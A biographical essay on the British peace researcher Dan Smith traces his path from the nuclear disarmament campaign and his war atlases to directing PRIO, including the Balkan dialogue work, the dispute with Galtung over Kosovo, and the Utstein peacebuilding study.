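# Dan Smith, peace researcher: his career and public positions from the nuclear disarmament movement to directing SIPRI

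## Career outline, early work on nuclear disarmament, and the atlases

Dan Smith (born 1951) is a British peace researcher and author who has led the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the London charity International Alert and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Peace research is the academic study of the causes of war and the conditions for peace. Before entering the field, Smith took a degree in English literature and had his first job in the British movement against nuclear weapons. For most of his career he has tried to combine research with policy engagement, meaning efforts to influence political decisions by advising ministries, hosting talks or other means. Over the decades his subjects widened from nuclear weapons to civil war, climate change and human security, which is the safety and welfare of people and not only of states.

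PRIO, which dates from 1959, studies what makes for peaceful relations between states, groups and people. In Smith's time it also took up dialogue work, which means organised meetings between members of communities in conflict, below the level of official negotiation. International Alert does peacebuilding, which is long-term work on the political, economic and social conditions that make violence less likely, before, during or after a war. SIPRI gathers data on weapons, military spending and arms control (agreed limits on the number, type or use of weapons). Its annual SIPRI Yearbook contains data and analysis on armaments, disarmament and armed conflict. PRIO and SIPRI each receive a core grant, which is yearly funding that they may spend as they choose rather than on a particular project.

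### Posts and honours

Most of the dates below come from short biographies of Smith published by Myriad Editions (which publishes his atlases), 38 North (a website about North Korea that lists him among its authors) and the World Economic Forum. Authors usually supply such biographies themselves, so agreement between two of them is weak confirmation.

| Years | Post or honour | Where the dates come from |
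|---|---|---|
| 1973–76 | Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND): national organiser, then General Secretary | Smith's recollection |
| 1981–82 | Chair, European Nuclear Disarmament (unpaid) | Smith's recollection |
| 1984–87 | Vice-chair, CND (unpaid) | Smith's recollection |
| 1988–93 | Transnational Institute, Amsterdam: Associate Director, then Director from 1991 | World Economic Forum; elsewhere the start is 1989 |
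| 1992–2006 | Chair, Institute for War and Peace Reporting, which supports journalists in conflict zones | Myriad Editions; elsewhere the start is 1993 |
| 1993–2001 | Director, PRIO | No disagreement |
| 2001–03 | Senior Adviser, PRIO | World Economic Forum |
| 2002 | OBE, a British state honour | Myriad Editions; a former colleague remembers 2003 |
| 2003–15 | Secretary General, International Alert | No disagreement |
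| 2010–11 | Chair, Advisory Group of the UN Peacebuilding Fund | No disagreement |
| 2014–17 | Professor of Peace and Conflict, University of Manchester | 38 North; elsewhere the appointment is 2013 |
| 2015–25 | Director, SIPRI | 38 North |
| Undated | Jeju 4.3 Peace Prize (South Korea) | World Economic Forum |

Some of these gaps probably exist because jobs were announced before they began, or honours before their ceremonies. Smith's account of his time at the Transnational Institute is a little odder. He recalls that he had only just signed a two-year contract as its director when PRIO chose him in August 1992, but he does not mention the three years he had already spent there as the director's deputy.

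### The interview behind much of the story

Stein Tønnesson, a historian who succeeded Smith at PRIO, interviewed him for *The Peace Policy Maker*. PRIO posted the text online in September 2020, and Tønnesson included it in his 2022 collection *Lives in Peace Research*. Because of the pandemic, they spoke by computer between Stockholm and Oslo. The conversation is long, candid, often funny, and friendly. Smith had trained Tønnesson in the director's job, and Tønnesson says near the start how well he did it.

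In his editor's note, Tønnesson warns that the interviews rest almost entirely on memory, that he and his colleagues revised most of them with the interviewees, and that nobody reviewed them systematically as an editor. (PRIO also put full transcripts online, according to *From Controversy to Excellence*, Tønnesson's introduction to the series.) He dates the original interviews to 2018–19 and mentions updates up to August 2021. Smith's chapter fits neither date and is best read as his view in mid-2020, because he discusses the pandemic and treats the extension of New START, the 2010 treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, as an open question. The two governments extended the treaty in February 2021 for five more years, to February 2026.

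Smith's own account is good evidence for why he did things, what he regrets and roughly in what order events came, but much weaker evidence for results. When he credits one of his decisions with an institute's growth, a reader needs the institute's accounts or budgets, or a colleague's differing recollection, to check the claim. Smith seems aware of the problem. He told Tønnesson that people look back over a life and pick out whatever points towards the person they now know, but that his own career had no such direction: "I just meandered along doing what I was interested in."

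### From English literature to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament

Smith started at Cambridge in 1970, wrote a dissertation on the poet W. B. Yeats and never earned a doctorate or a degree in social science. The World Economic Forum calls him a postgraduate, but Smith says that Cambridge then gave its graduates a master's degree after another two and a half years, without further study. He concedes that more theory and method would sometimes have helped him, but thinks that having no single discipline made it easier to look at a question from several sides.

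Smith entered politics through a student sit-in in 1972 against the system of three-hour examinations. He joined more or less because it seemed a good idea, got to know the politically active students, and within a couple of months was on the student union's executive. By graduation he wanted what he called a movement job. He saw a tiny advertisement for one at CND, which he had assumed was probably defunct.

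That was an understandable mistake. CND had been a mass movement from 1958 until about 1963, when the Partial Test Ban Treaty made its cause somewhat less urgent. Its radicals then left for the campaigns against the Vietnam War and apartheid. When Smith arrived as national organiser in June 1973, he found four staff in two dusty rooms in central London, and four or five thousand members. That autumn the General Secretary decided to retire, and he and the chairman offered the post to Smith, who had just turned 22.

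Smith, the new General Secretary, thought CND's leaflets pleased people who already agreed with them. He conceded that they had some use for recruitment, but thought they would not win over anyone with an open mind and a few questions. During 1974 and 1975 he and his colleagues published pamphlets, fact sheets and briefings built on facts and arguments, and he wrote a monthly briefing for Members of Parliament. He reasoned that CND was no longer a mass movement and would not become one soon, so it should build strength in Parliament. Smith now says his forecast was wrong, since the crowds were back by the beginning of 1980. The only description of the briefings is his own, and he does not claim that they changed a vote.

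They did change his own plans. He found that research was the part of the job he liked, and through it he met people who did it for a living: Andrew Mack, who later wrote speeches for the UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan; David Holloway, an expert on Soviet strategy; and Mary Kaldor, then at a research unit at Sussex University. He worked on a pamphlet with Kaldor, Holloway and Robin Cook, a future foreign secretary. Early in 1975 he invited himself to lunch with Mack to ask whether someone like him could get a research grant. Kaldor helped him write the proposal, he got the grant, and in January 1976 he left CND's payroll for full-time research on British defence policy. He then made a precarious living from grants, writing and, in the later 1980s, three published crime novels.

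### The argument over NATO's nuclear weapons

In December 1979 NATO decided to base American cruise missiles in western Europe, including Britain. At the time, a British government booklet, *Protect and Survive*, was advising people on how to survive a nuclear attack. In January 1980 the historian Michael Howard wrote to *The Times* in favour of reviving civil defence. E. P. Thompson, another historian, who wrote *The Making of the English Working Class*, replied with *Protest and Survive*. Thompson (1980) opens with Howard's letter, and its title is a retort to the booklet's. According to Senate House Library's *Protest and Survive*, Thompson thought the way to survive was to get rid of the weapons through mass protest.

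In October 1980 Penguin published a collection of essays that Smith and Thompson had edited. It had the same title as the pamphlet and included one essay by Smith. His role in the movement's revival is easily overstated. Chris Harman, a leading member of the Socialist Workers Party, wrote that autumn that Thompson had done more than anyone else to revive the movement, adding only that Thompson was not alone in making the arguments (Harman 1980). A year later at least a quarter of a million people marched with CND in London.

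Smith's other book of that year, *The Defence of the Realm in the 1980s* (Smith, 1980), examined how the cost of weapons, new technology, shifts in the balance of power, and strategic thinking in both East and West narrowed a British government's choices in defence. One chapter treats disarmament as a form of security. His essay in *Protest and Survive* took up a smaller question, and understanding it requires knowing the case he was attacking.

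Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had helped to start Britain's wartime bomb project, set out that case in the London Review of Books in March 1981, in a review of *Protest and Survive* and three other books. The argument is that each superpower could still destroy the other after being attacked, because nobody had a reliable way of finding missile submarines, so neither could gain by striking first. To be deterred, a government considering an attack need only believe that retaliation is a serious possibility, since responsible leaders, in Peierls's phrase, "do not gamble at long odds on the survival of their country". Fear of a general nuclear war also makes statesmen cautious and gives them a reason to negotiate over arms control.

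A conventional invasion was harder to deter, because the United States could not credibly threaten to invite its own destruction over a Soviet advance into western Europe. NATO therefore planned to use tactical nuclear weapons, smaller ones for the battlefield, if the enemy was about to overrun its troops. Larger conventional armies would have needed a great deal of manpower, which no Western government was keen to ask of its voters. There were other arguments for Britain's own missiles. Some people saw them as insurance in case America lost interest in Europe. Others thought a second government able to start a nuclear exchange might make Moscow slightly more careful, or that the weapons gave Britain a seat in important negotiations. Lawrence Freedman, whose *Britain and Nuclear Weapons* Peierls admired, found the arguments for and against keeping them fairly evenly balanced.

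Smith rejected the premise that NATO was weaker than the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, in troops and non-nuclear weapons. If he was right, western Europe could defend itself without tactical nuclear weapons, and the main reason for having them disappeared.

The strength of the argument depends largely on how one counts. The Warsaw Pact had many more tanks, so anyone who denied its superiority had to point to the quality of Western equipment, or to doubts about how hard Polish and Czechoslovak soldiers would fight. The argument also doesn't address retaliation between the superpowers, and a reader could accept all of Smith's figures and still believe in that, as Peierls did. Peierls nevertheless agreed that Britain should oppose both the cruise missiles and NATO's reliance on tactical weapons. His reasons, which did not depend on Smith's figures, were that using tactical weapons would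 probably devastate the territory NATO meant to defend, and that the cruise missiles only added to an arsenal that was already far too big. He disagreed with Thompson over unilateral disarmament, the idea that Britain should give up its nuclear weapons first and hope that others would follow.

That was the main dividing line in British politics too. David Owen, a former Labour foreign secretary, called his 1980 pamphlet *Negotiate and Survive*. From further left, Harman's party thought Thompson's strategy inadequate, and Socialist Worker's *An Open Letter to EP Thompson* (1981) argued that stopping the bomb would take a revolution. Both attacks were aimed at Thompson. The American edition of the book had an easier reception. Tullos's review for a Southern magazine, *Protest and Survive* (1982), called it a powerful gift to the growing American movement, though the essays he picked out were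 by other contributors.

Smith continued to publish on nuclear weapons into the 1990s. With Kaldor he edited *Disarming Europe* (1982), which included an essay on how a country might defend itself without nuclear weapons. *Prospectus for a Habitable Planet*, again with Thompson, came out in 1987. In 1996, while he was running PRIO, he published a chapter titled *The Uselessness and the Role of Nuclear Weapons* (Smith, 1996).

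He also worked for the movement without pay. By his account, he chaired European Nuclear Disarmament, the campaign for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Europe, in 1981–82. Its founding appeal had appeared alongside Thompson's pamphlet, according to Salisbury CND's *Protest and Survive* (2024). From 1984 to 1987 he was vice-chair of CND, which by then employed 40 or 50 people. Much of that job was personnel work, including job descriptions, terms of employment and grievance procedures. Smith found it a bit of a paradox that unpaid part-timers were managing a full-time staff. The unpaid work was part of the reason he had so little money, but it also gave him some management experience, and by the end of the decade he had decided that his ideal job would be to run a small peace research institute.

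### The atlases

Smith's atlases are probably his most widely read work. His reason for making them goes back to the complaint about CND's leaflets. He told Tønnesson that experts are usually bad at talking to people outside their field, and that many readers take in a picture more easily than a page of prose.

He made the first, *The War Atlas* (1983), with the socialist economist Michael Kidron. It includes sections on war since 1945, weaponry, resources, the arms market and "collateral damage". A bookseller's blurb on PaperBackSwap mentions forty colour maps and cartograms (maps that resize each country by a quantity such as the size of its army). The map format was itself political. *(Re)Placing America*, a thesis on Cold War maps, describes how the US Defense Department used maps to argue for nuclear deterrence while protest groups drew their own in reply.

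The book's opening section covers wars since 1945, and mapping them requires a rule for what counts as a war. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish university project that many peace researchers now rely on, records an armed conflict when fighting that involves a government kills at least 25 people in a year, and a war when it kills 1,000. It takes its figures largely from news reports, so a war that few journalists can reach may look smaller than it is. The fighting in Northern Ireland passed the lower threshold in many years but never came near the higher one, so a mapmaker would colour in the whole United Kingdom under the first rule and leave it blank under the second. A single shade for "war" also makes a conflict with 1,000 deaths look the same as one with 100,000, and a large empty country catches the eye before a small crowded one. A cartogram can correct for size, but it gives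 countries shapes that readers no longer recognise. A map of where people fought does not show who armed them either. That needs its own map, which is one argument for making an atlas instead of a single map.

In *Maps and Politics*, according to Times Higher Education's *Conspiracy of cartographers*, the historian Jeremy Black argues that a maker's judgement enters at every step, from the projection and scale to the choice and order of the maps. Black was writing about atlases in general, but his criticism applies more strongly to an atlas whose authors also campaign. Reviewers liked Smith's later atlases. *The Independent* put the eighth edition of *The State of the World Atlas* among its ten best atlases in 2012, and a reviewer in *New African* admired how quickly the graphics in the ninth made the statistics clear. This praise is for readability and doesn't show whether the numbers were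 right.

The war atlas went through four editions. Kidron and Smith revised it in 1991 as *The New State of War and Peace*. The atlas had begun as a publisher's project, but for the third edition, *The State of War and Peace Atlas* (Smith, Sandberg and colleagues, 1997), Smith brought in researchers from PRIO, including Pavel Baev and Wenche Hauge. The fourth edition followed in 2003.

Smith remembers the war atlas as leading on to *The State of the World Atlas*. It did lead him to that series, but he did not create it. Library records show that Kidron published a *New State of the World Atlas* in 1984 and another in 1991. Smith took over with the sixth edition in 1999 and produced five editions, which covered a much broader range of subjects than war. He also made three editions of *The State of the Middle East Atlas* between 2006 and 2015. While preparing the tenth *State of the World*,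 which came out in 2020, he told Tønnesson that it would be his last atlas, and 38 North lists none after it.

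## Directing the Peace Research Institute Oslo, 1993–2001: should a research institute take part in politics?

Smith owed his move to Oslo to Nils Petter Gleditsch, a senior PRIO researcher who edited its *Journal of Peace Research* and later argued with him about climate change. In 1991 Gleditsch asked Smith to help with a study of how cuts in military spending affect an economy. Afterwards he sent Smith the advertisement for PRIO's directorship, with a note suggesting it as his next job. Smith became director in April 1993 and served two four-year terms, the most PRIO allows.

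Smith arrived at PRIO wanting it to supply governments with evidence that could help them prevent violence or make it less terrible. He told Tønnesson that a study of the warning signs of war could provide such evidence as well as test a theory of why wars happen. He thought an institute could both study people on opposite sides of a conflict and work directly with them.

Smith says a long scholarly report gives a government useful background, but a conversation and a two-page note usually have more effect, because the people who decide have no time for anything longer. He thinks the note should stress the recommendations, in plain English, and show the evidence behind them. Somebody more junior can then look at the report. He adds that officials often don't want to admit that an idea came from an outside researcher, which makes his claim about two-page notes hard to test.

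Some of PRIO's researchers did not share Smith's ambition to influence policy. He suspects that academics who disdain such influence are sometimes protecting themselves, but researchers also have better reasons to be reluctant. A two-page brief leaves little room for doubts, and a researcher who needs a ministry's money or files has a motive to soften the findings.

In the 1980s the Norwegian Foreign Ministry let the historian Hilde Henriksen Waage, later Smith's deputy for part of his time as director, read classified papers for a thesis on Norway and the founding of Israel. The ministry reserved the right to see the manuscript before publication, as she recounts in an interview, Syse (2020), *Searching the Archives for a Missing Peace*. Senior diplomats then demanded forty changes, according to the book version of the interview, Syse (2022). After she finished her doctorate, Smith suggested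 that she write a proper assessment of the secret Norwegian channel behind the 1993 Oslo accords between Israel and the Palestinians. Her first report gave some of the credit to people other than Terje Rød-Larsen, the Norwegian best known for it, and several political figures attacked her. The suggestion counts in Smith's favour, because PRIO was taking the Foreign Ministry's money when he proposed scrutinising one of Norwegian diplomacy's proudest achievements. It is only one case, though, and the story of the suggestion comes from Smith, who says he heard it from Waage.

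### The institute in 1993

By Smith's count, PRIO had nine researchers when he arrived, most of them doctoral candidates. It had five permanent posts, but two of the people holding them were on long leave and a third was leaving. About two thirds of its income came from a single core grant from the education ministry.

Grete Thingelstad, PRIO's administrative director from 1989 to 1995, remembers the grant as about half (Tønnesson 2019, *Managing Peace Researchers*). Lene Kristin Borg, who took the same job in 1998, explains in the same joint interview that PRIO kept its project money in separate accounts, so the two figures may measure different things. On either figure, one budget that cut the grant could have badly damaged the institute.

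Smith took over an institute that his predecessor, Sverre Lodgaard, had already reorganised firmly. A speaker at Lodgaard's farewell lunch said PRIO had gone from anarchy to dictatorship, and that she was in favour of the dictatorship. Lodgaard had brought in projects with UN funding, and PRIO had won a grant from the Ford Foundation and signed a publishing agreement with SAGE. According to the annual reports Thingelstad brought to the interview, turnover was a little under 4 million kroner in 1984, 10 million in 1989 and 12 or 13 million before she left. The core grant hardly changed over those years, so nearly all the growth came from projects, and PRIO was relying on project money well before Smith arrived.

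Almost at once, Smith had to defend the institute's existence against a proposal to improve efficiency by merging PRIO with the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI) and the Fridtjof Nansen Institute. He had to sit on a committee about the proposal under Geir Lundestad, the director of the Nobel Institute. A merger had obvious appeal because a small capital had three institutes working on foreign affairs, each with its own administration. Smith argued that a country needs more than one centre of knowledge, that separate institutes compete for grants, and that their overheads were tiny by the standards of a government department.

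The merger did not happen, either then or when the idea was raised again later. Tønnesson partly credits the Nansen Institute's statutes, which oblige it to stay in Fridtjof Nansen's old house. Smith recalls that a clause in PRIO's own statutes also helped, because it would have given all of PRIO's assets to the Institute for Social Research if PRIO closed. He regards PRIO's later growth as proof that independence worked. The growth shows that PRIO could thrive alone, but nobody knows how a merged institute would have done.

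### Paying for growth

Towards the end of Smith's first term, in about 1996 or 1997, it became clear that the core grant would shrink a good deal. Smith and Helga Løtuft, then the administrative director, based the next application on what they wanted PRIO to do rather than dividing the likely money among existing activities. They worked out how many posts their plans needed and priced each one from experience. The total implied a big expansion in a year when the grant would fall. The board backed it, and by Smith's account the figures had proved roughly right when he checked nearly two years later. The plan was still a gamble, because an institute that hires in expectation of grants it has not yet won may be unable to pay its staff.

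PRIO also began giving permanent contracts to junior researchers, which Smith thinks may have been unprecedented in Norway. He thought PRIO was risking fairly little, since an institute that runs out of money makes people redundant whatever their contracts say. He thought Scandinavians did not realise "how impermanent permanence is". But the contracts still showed younger staff that PRIO was committed to them.

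The core grant had always covered senior salaries. Now everybody, including the director, had to raise part or all of their pay from projects, and this change hurt. Smith explains it by saying that if the grant is *n* and the institute wants to spend 4*n*, it has to find 3*n* elsewhere.

Borg remembers this somewhat differently. When she arrived in 1998, she says, the core grant still paid the permanent researchers, and they had no responsibility for raising money. By her account, she changed this slowly, helped by new funding rules that were forcing every Norwegian institute in the same direction. At NUPI, Thingelstad saw the core grant drop from 80 to 40 per cent of funding in a single year. Some of PRIO's researchers objected that they were academics, not consultants, and that having to register their hours and bring in their own funding would take away their freedom to choose what to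 study. PRIO eventually made the change easier to accept by paying a bonus to anyone who brought in more than the required 1,200 paid hours.

Smith may have made the decision years before it had much effect, or he may have merged two periods in his memory. Any director would probably have had to make this change. The backwards budget and the junior contracts seem more like his own doing, though he shares the credit for the budget with Løtuft.

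PRIO had hired a foreigner partly in the hope of raising money abroad, but little came. Smith found that foreign donors knew how rich Norway was and wondered why Norwegians were asking them for money. Tønnesson says Smith's real success was with the Norwegian Foreign Ministry, where he got on well with Jan Egeland, its state secretary until 1997, and with several of Egeland's successors. His timing was also lucky, because after the Cold War civil wars and the risk of genocide had become urgent questions for European governments, and PRIO studied these subjects.

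Smith says PRIO had more than thirty researchers when he left. Just before he stepped down, PRIO made its most ambitious application yet, to the Research Council of Norway's new Centres of Excellence scheme. He expected to lose, but thought applying would at least make his colleagues discuss what they wanted to do. PRIO submitted a short application, and Tønnesson, who took over the process, saw the full one through. In 2002 PRIO won more than ten million kroner a year for ten years, not far short of its entire turnover when Thingelstad left. The money paid for a Centre for the Study of Civil War, the only social science centre in that round.

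Smith can fairly claim to have started the bid, but it also depended on a research record that others had built, above all Gleditsch. PRIO credits Gleditsch with an essential role in making the institute and its journal strong in quantitative research. According to Tønnesson, the main heroes of Gudleiv Forr's book on PRIO's first fifty years are Gleditsch, Waage and the founder, Johan Galtung. Smith had expected to leave an institute more involved in policy, and he finds it surprising that his lasting legacy was much stronger academic research.

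### Dialogue work in the Balkans and Cyprus

The Balkan project began at the Nansen Academy, a school in Lillehammer. In 1995, during the war in Bosnia, the academy began inviting people from across the former Yugoslavia to courses on democracy and conflict resolution. PRIO sat on the steering group with Norwegian Church Aid and the Norwegian Red Cross, according to *dialog mer enn ord* (2022), a Norwegian-language history of the project, and the Foreign Ministry provided solid funding. Smith lectured there that autumn and thinks he did so more often than any other visitor.

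Over time the courses shifted from teaching to dialogue. *interethnic dialogue* (2022), a paper on the same Nansen website, explains why that seemed to work. Participants lived together for three months, far from the war and from pressure by relatives and colleagues. They could compare their accounts of what had happened and why, and they spent enough everyday time together to stop seeing each other only as Serbs or Albanians. Some became friends, and those friendships later kept the network together.

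In the summer of 1997 two former students from Priština, one Serbian and one Albanian, asked Smith to give a talk in their city. He said yes to be nice, sure they would never manage to arrange it, but they organised a three-day seminar at Herceg Novi, on the coast of Montenegro. One of the three lecturers dropped out, complaining that the organisers were unprofessional. Fog diverted Smith's plane, and another former student found someone to drive him through the mountains at night. With a lecturer missing, Smith and Steinar Bryn of the Nansen Academy dropped the programme and improvised. Smith calls the result "tremendously successful". He thinks the improvising helped because it forced the two men to respond to Serbs and Albanians who had arrived believing they already knew what the other side thought.

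A permanent project followed, with four dialogue centres at first and eight by 2001, the date that Human Rights House (2005) gives. PRIO's project page lists the eight in Sarajevo, Mostar, Banja Luka, Osijek, Podgorica, Belgrade, Priština and Skopje, with an average of four full-time local staff each. They ran residential seminars of three or four days, training courses, public debates and radio programmes. By 2002 several thousand people had been trained, according to Aarbakke (2002), *Mutual Learning*, a PRIO report on the project. This figure measures activity and is little evidence of whether anybody's behaviour changed.

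The best outside evidence on that came later, when Devine, Nikolic and Stokke reviewed the network for the Chr. Michelsen Institute in Bergen (*Keep on Talking!*, 2008). They found that it had clearly improved ethnic relations in particular communities, by changing the attitudes and actions of influential individuals and by giving institutions chances to cooperate. They could not reach a firm conclusion about lasting peace, because national politics could undo local gains and the network had very little influence over it. Both findings are believable, though the local result may slightly overstate the method's effect, since people who agree to attend a dialogue seminar are probably already more open than their neighbours. The review also came seven years after Smith's directorship, and much of the credit belongs to Bryn and the local staff.

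PRIO played a smaller role in Cyprus, where it had an office in the Ledra Palace, in the UN zone that divides the island, where Greek Cypriots and Turkish Cypriots could meet. Smith says that no real research went on there in his time. He says similar work between Greeks and Turks contributed to the thaw between their governments that started in 1999. It may have, but the two foreign ministers were already talking that summer, and then earthquakes struck both countries and each sent rescuers to the other. The effect of a few seminars would be hard to distinguish from the effects of these larger events.

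Smith regrets that neither project became part of PRIO's mainstream research. A few researchers took part, most often Inger Skjelsbæk, later a professor of psychology, but even a full-time coordinator in Oslo could not draw in the rest. Smith says this is because academics are slow to take up anything new. His own reforms may have contributed, since researchers who had to fund their salaries from projects had less time for a seminar in Mostar. Combining the projects with research also poses a problem, because people may speak less freely about their neighbours in front of someone collecting material for an article.

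Smith ran both projects for a while after 2001. His successor, Tønnesson, then tried to bring more research into the Balkan work, without much success, and it separated from PRIO. Tønnesson successfully lobbied the Foreign Ministry for a proper centre in Cyprus with local researchers, which achieved the combination Smith had wanted.

### Kosovo and the quarrel with Galtung

Galtung was a Norwegian sociologist who had also founded PRIO's journal, in 1964. In their introduction to a special issue on his work, Schneider and Gleditsch (2026) call him both highly cited and controversial. His best-known idea is structural violence, the harm that social arrangements such as extreme poverty do to people without anyone attacking them. On that view, peace researchers have to study injustice as well as war. Security studies is narrower and focuses mostly on how states can deal with threats.

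Smith knew Galtung from the 1980s and invited him back to lecture. They fell out in 1999, when NATO bombed Serbia for eleven weeks to stop its campaign against the Albanians of Kosovo. Smith does not state his position in the interview, but he says that Galtung was very critical of that position and that he thought Galtung was too soft on Serbian nationalism. Smith presumably supported the bombing, at least in part.

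He had been writing about such questions for some years. His chapter "Interventionist Dilemmas and Justice" appeared in PRIO's *Humanitarian Force* in 1997, and another, "Legitimacy, Justice and Preventive Intervention", followed in 1998. *Humanitarian intervention and just war* (Fixdal and Smith, 1998) discussed the link between armed intervention and the just war tradition. This is the one subject on which Smith says his literature degree clearly helped him.

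The just war tradition is a list of tests for going to war: a just cause, the right intention, a legitimate authority, no remaining alternative, a reasonable chance of success, and harm in proportion to the good. Kosovo shows why people who accept the same tests can still disagree. Serbian forces were killing Albanians and driving them from their homes, which is about as strong a cause for intervention as there can be. But the UN Security Council had not authorised the bombing, and most of the refugees fled or were driven out after it began. Whether someone approves of the war therefore tends to depend on whether they give more weight to the cause or to authority and consequences.

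PRIO's own publications were more cautious than Galtung's complaints suggest. In *Sovereign Intervention*, a collection edited by McDermott (1999), PRIO and NUPI authors accepted that sovereignty had lost some of its exclusiveness but warned against reckless intervention without international restraints, so the book can hardly be read as endorsing a war without a UN mandate.

That June, Galtung told a German weekly that he did not think peace was coming (Brkic and Kreller 1999, *Walker hat die US-Politik legitimiert*). He expected a three-way conflict between NATO, the Serbs and the Albanians, and said the Albanians would soon learn that a NATO protectorate had nothing to do with freedom or independence, because the Americans had other plans. He was partly right, as Albanian crowds attacked Serbs and fought with NATO troops in March 2004. But Kosovo declared independence in 2008 with American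 support, close to the opposite of what he predicted.

At a conference in Tromsø in about 2000, Smith heard Galtung say that PRIO had become just a security studies institute. In his obituary of Galtung for PRIO, Gleditsch remembers a similar jibe, that the institute should rename itself something like the Norwegian Institute for Security Research. The complaint was older than Kosovo and Smith's directorship. Thingelstad seems to remember Galtung grumbling, in about 1990, that PRIO's new research had too much security in it and not enough peace. Kosovo probably sharpened a disagreement that had begun under Lodgaard, Smith's predecessor. Critics of SIPRI later made a related charge against Smith as its director.

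Smith answered that PRIO was doing serious research and bringing enemies together in the Balkans, which was close to what Galtung had dreamed of decades earlier. This is a good answer to the claim that PRIO had become only a security institute, but it describes the research less well, because Smith himself admitted that the dialogue work never became part of it.

Tunander (2021), in *PRIO [Founded by Johan Galtung]*, repeated a version of Galtung's charge, accusing PRIO of silently disciplining researchers who question American wars. Ola Tunander had worked there since before Smith's time, but his essay came out twenty years after Smith stepped down as director. Smith thinks the quarrel of 1999 had no particular effect on PRIO, and Borg, who ran its administration for more than two decades, never met Galtung. When PRIO won the Centre of Excellence award in 2002, Gleditsch emailed Galtung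 to say that part of the honour was his and asked whether he wasn't a bit proud even so. Galtung would not say yes but did not deny it.

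## Peacebuilding and climate change, 2002–2015: the Utstein study, International Alert and the UN Peacebuilding Fund

Smith stayed on at PRIO as an adviser after 2001, and the Norwegian Foreign Ministry asked him to lead a study of what Norway, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain were doing under the name of peacebuilding. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, then UN Secretary-General, had introduced the term in 1992 for work that follows a war. By the late 1990s all four governments were funding such work, but none had a single settled policy on it.

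### The Utstein study

The study takes its name from Utstein Abbey, near Stavanger, where the four countries' development ministers met in 1999 and declared that donors needed to get their act together. A research team in each country went through its government's files, following PRIO's instructions, and wrote a study of national policy. Smith (2004) drew the results together in *Towards a Strategic Framework for Peacebuilding*.

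The teams collected 336 projects (Smith later remembered about 350), nearly all in 13 countries and from 1997 to 2001. They included a project only if its paperwork showed that it was meant to help build peace. This was a sensible rule, because a new school in Mozambique may be peacebuilding or ordinary aid depending on why the donor paid for it.

| Donor | Security | Social and economic | Political | Reconciliation and justice | Other | Total |
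|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5 | 38 | 32 | 14 | 0 | 89 |
| Netherlands | 13 | 8 | 32 | 13 | 1 | 67 |
| Norway | 14 | 50 | 37 | 21 | 0 | 122 |
| Britain | 18 | 3 | 11 | 17 | 9 | 58 |
| All four | 50 | 99 | 112 | 65 | 10 | 336 |

The contrasts between the countries are striking but not very reliable. Nobody knew how many peacebuilding projects existed, so the teams could not draw a representative sample. They aimed for about ten projects of mixed type and size per country. The German and Norwegian teams could not work out what their governments had spent, and a simple count of projects gives a Norwegian-funded judo project in Afghanistan the same weight as a hospital.

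The researchers found no link between more than 55 per cent of the projects and any wider strategy for the country concerned. Smith called this a "strategic deficit". Sometimes there was no strategy, as in Afghanistan eighteen months after the international effort there began. In other countries a strategy existed but the projects were not tied to it. Mine clearance, demobilisation and economic projects seemed especially hard to connect to a strategy, apparently because everyone took their value for granted. But people did not always use the land that deminers had cleared, and a demobilised soldier without a job may turn to crime.

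The 55 per cent figure covers only what was in the files, and officials may have had good plans that they never wrote down. Smith's first answer is that more than half the files would hardly have left out a strategy if there had been one. That is a bit weak, since he also describes archives with missing and scattered documents. His better answer is that officials take their unwritten plans with them when they move on, so a ministry's institutional memory goes back only three or four years, while peacebuilding takes at least ten. He did not think the projects themselves were bad, and evaluators had found serious flaws in only a few.

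He recommended that each government write a general strategy, setting out when it would get involved and what it was good at, and a separate strategy for each country. The country strategy should begin with an analysis of the conflict, covering its long-term causes, the aims of the leaders on each side, the likely triggers of escalation and the role of neighbouring states. He said donors should do this together and divide the work. To speed this up, he proposed a standing committee, a research group on likely conflicts, a reserve of regional experts and a centre to monitor whether strategies were working.

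Some of his warnings were less welcome to aid ministries. The ministries had made "local ownership" a principle, but Smith warned that the people best able to run an aid project after a civil war often have ties to those who fought it. Aid could also distort a small economy. In Bosnia and Kosovo, a graduate working for a foreign charity, often as a driver or an interpreter, could earn six to ten times a teacher's salary.

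### The palette

The teams sorted the projects into 17 types, later 19, but still found some that fitted two types equally well. In one municipality, for example, a project rebuilt homes in a way designed to encourage local democracy, so it was both construction and politics. Aid officials usually spoke of a toolbox, but Smith objected that this makes peacebuilding sound like fixing a car, where the parts fit together in a known way. He preferred the word "palette", because a painter can mix colours into something new to suit a particular picture. Tønnesson calls the palette idea the biggest conceptual contribution he can remember Smith making.

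The image discourages standard packages, but it doesn't help a planner decide which activities to mix or how much of each to use. It also gives the planner no test of success comparable to a mechanic checking whether the car starts.

### Can anyone measure a project's effect on peace?

Smith thought that nobody could judge a single project's effect on peace. An evaluator can measure outputs, such as the number of mines removed or how a seminar changed its participants' attitudes. It is much harder to know whether these make war less likely, because prosperity in a district cleared of mines may cause resentment in the next, and extremists may attack because dialogue is going well. The four governments had evaluated about 40 per cent of the projects and still could not say what worked in general. Smith concluded that "we should simply admit failure". He wanted evaluators to keep checking outputs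 and spending, but to judge impact only for a donor's whole strategy in a country.

Officials and researchers discussed a draft at Asker, near Oslo, in December 2003. They agreed that there was a strategic deficit but disagreed about this proposal, which some thought meant giving up too early on something difficult but not impossible. A later UK Government review of peacebuilding also identified the deficit and added that it would remain until somebody took a political decision to remove it.

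The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets standards for aid, accepted part of Smith's case. Its *Draft DAC Guidance on Evaluating Conflict Prevention and Peacebuilding* (2008) cites his 336 projects and calls for evaluation of strategies, but also for systematic evaluation of all peacebuilding work. The foreword to the final version, *Evaluating Peacebuilding Activities in Settings of Conflict and Fragility* (2012), says that testing had disproved the old belief that evaluation in such places was impossible, which Smith had never claimed. On his narrower point, the same guidance acknowledges that tying a result to a single project is even harder in a conflict than in other aid work. It also describes programme design as still weak, eight years after his report.

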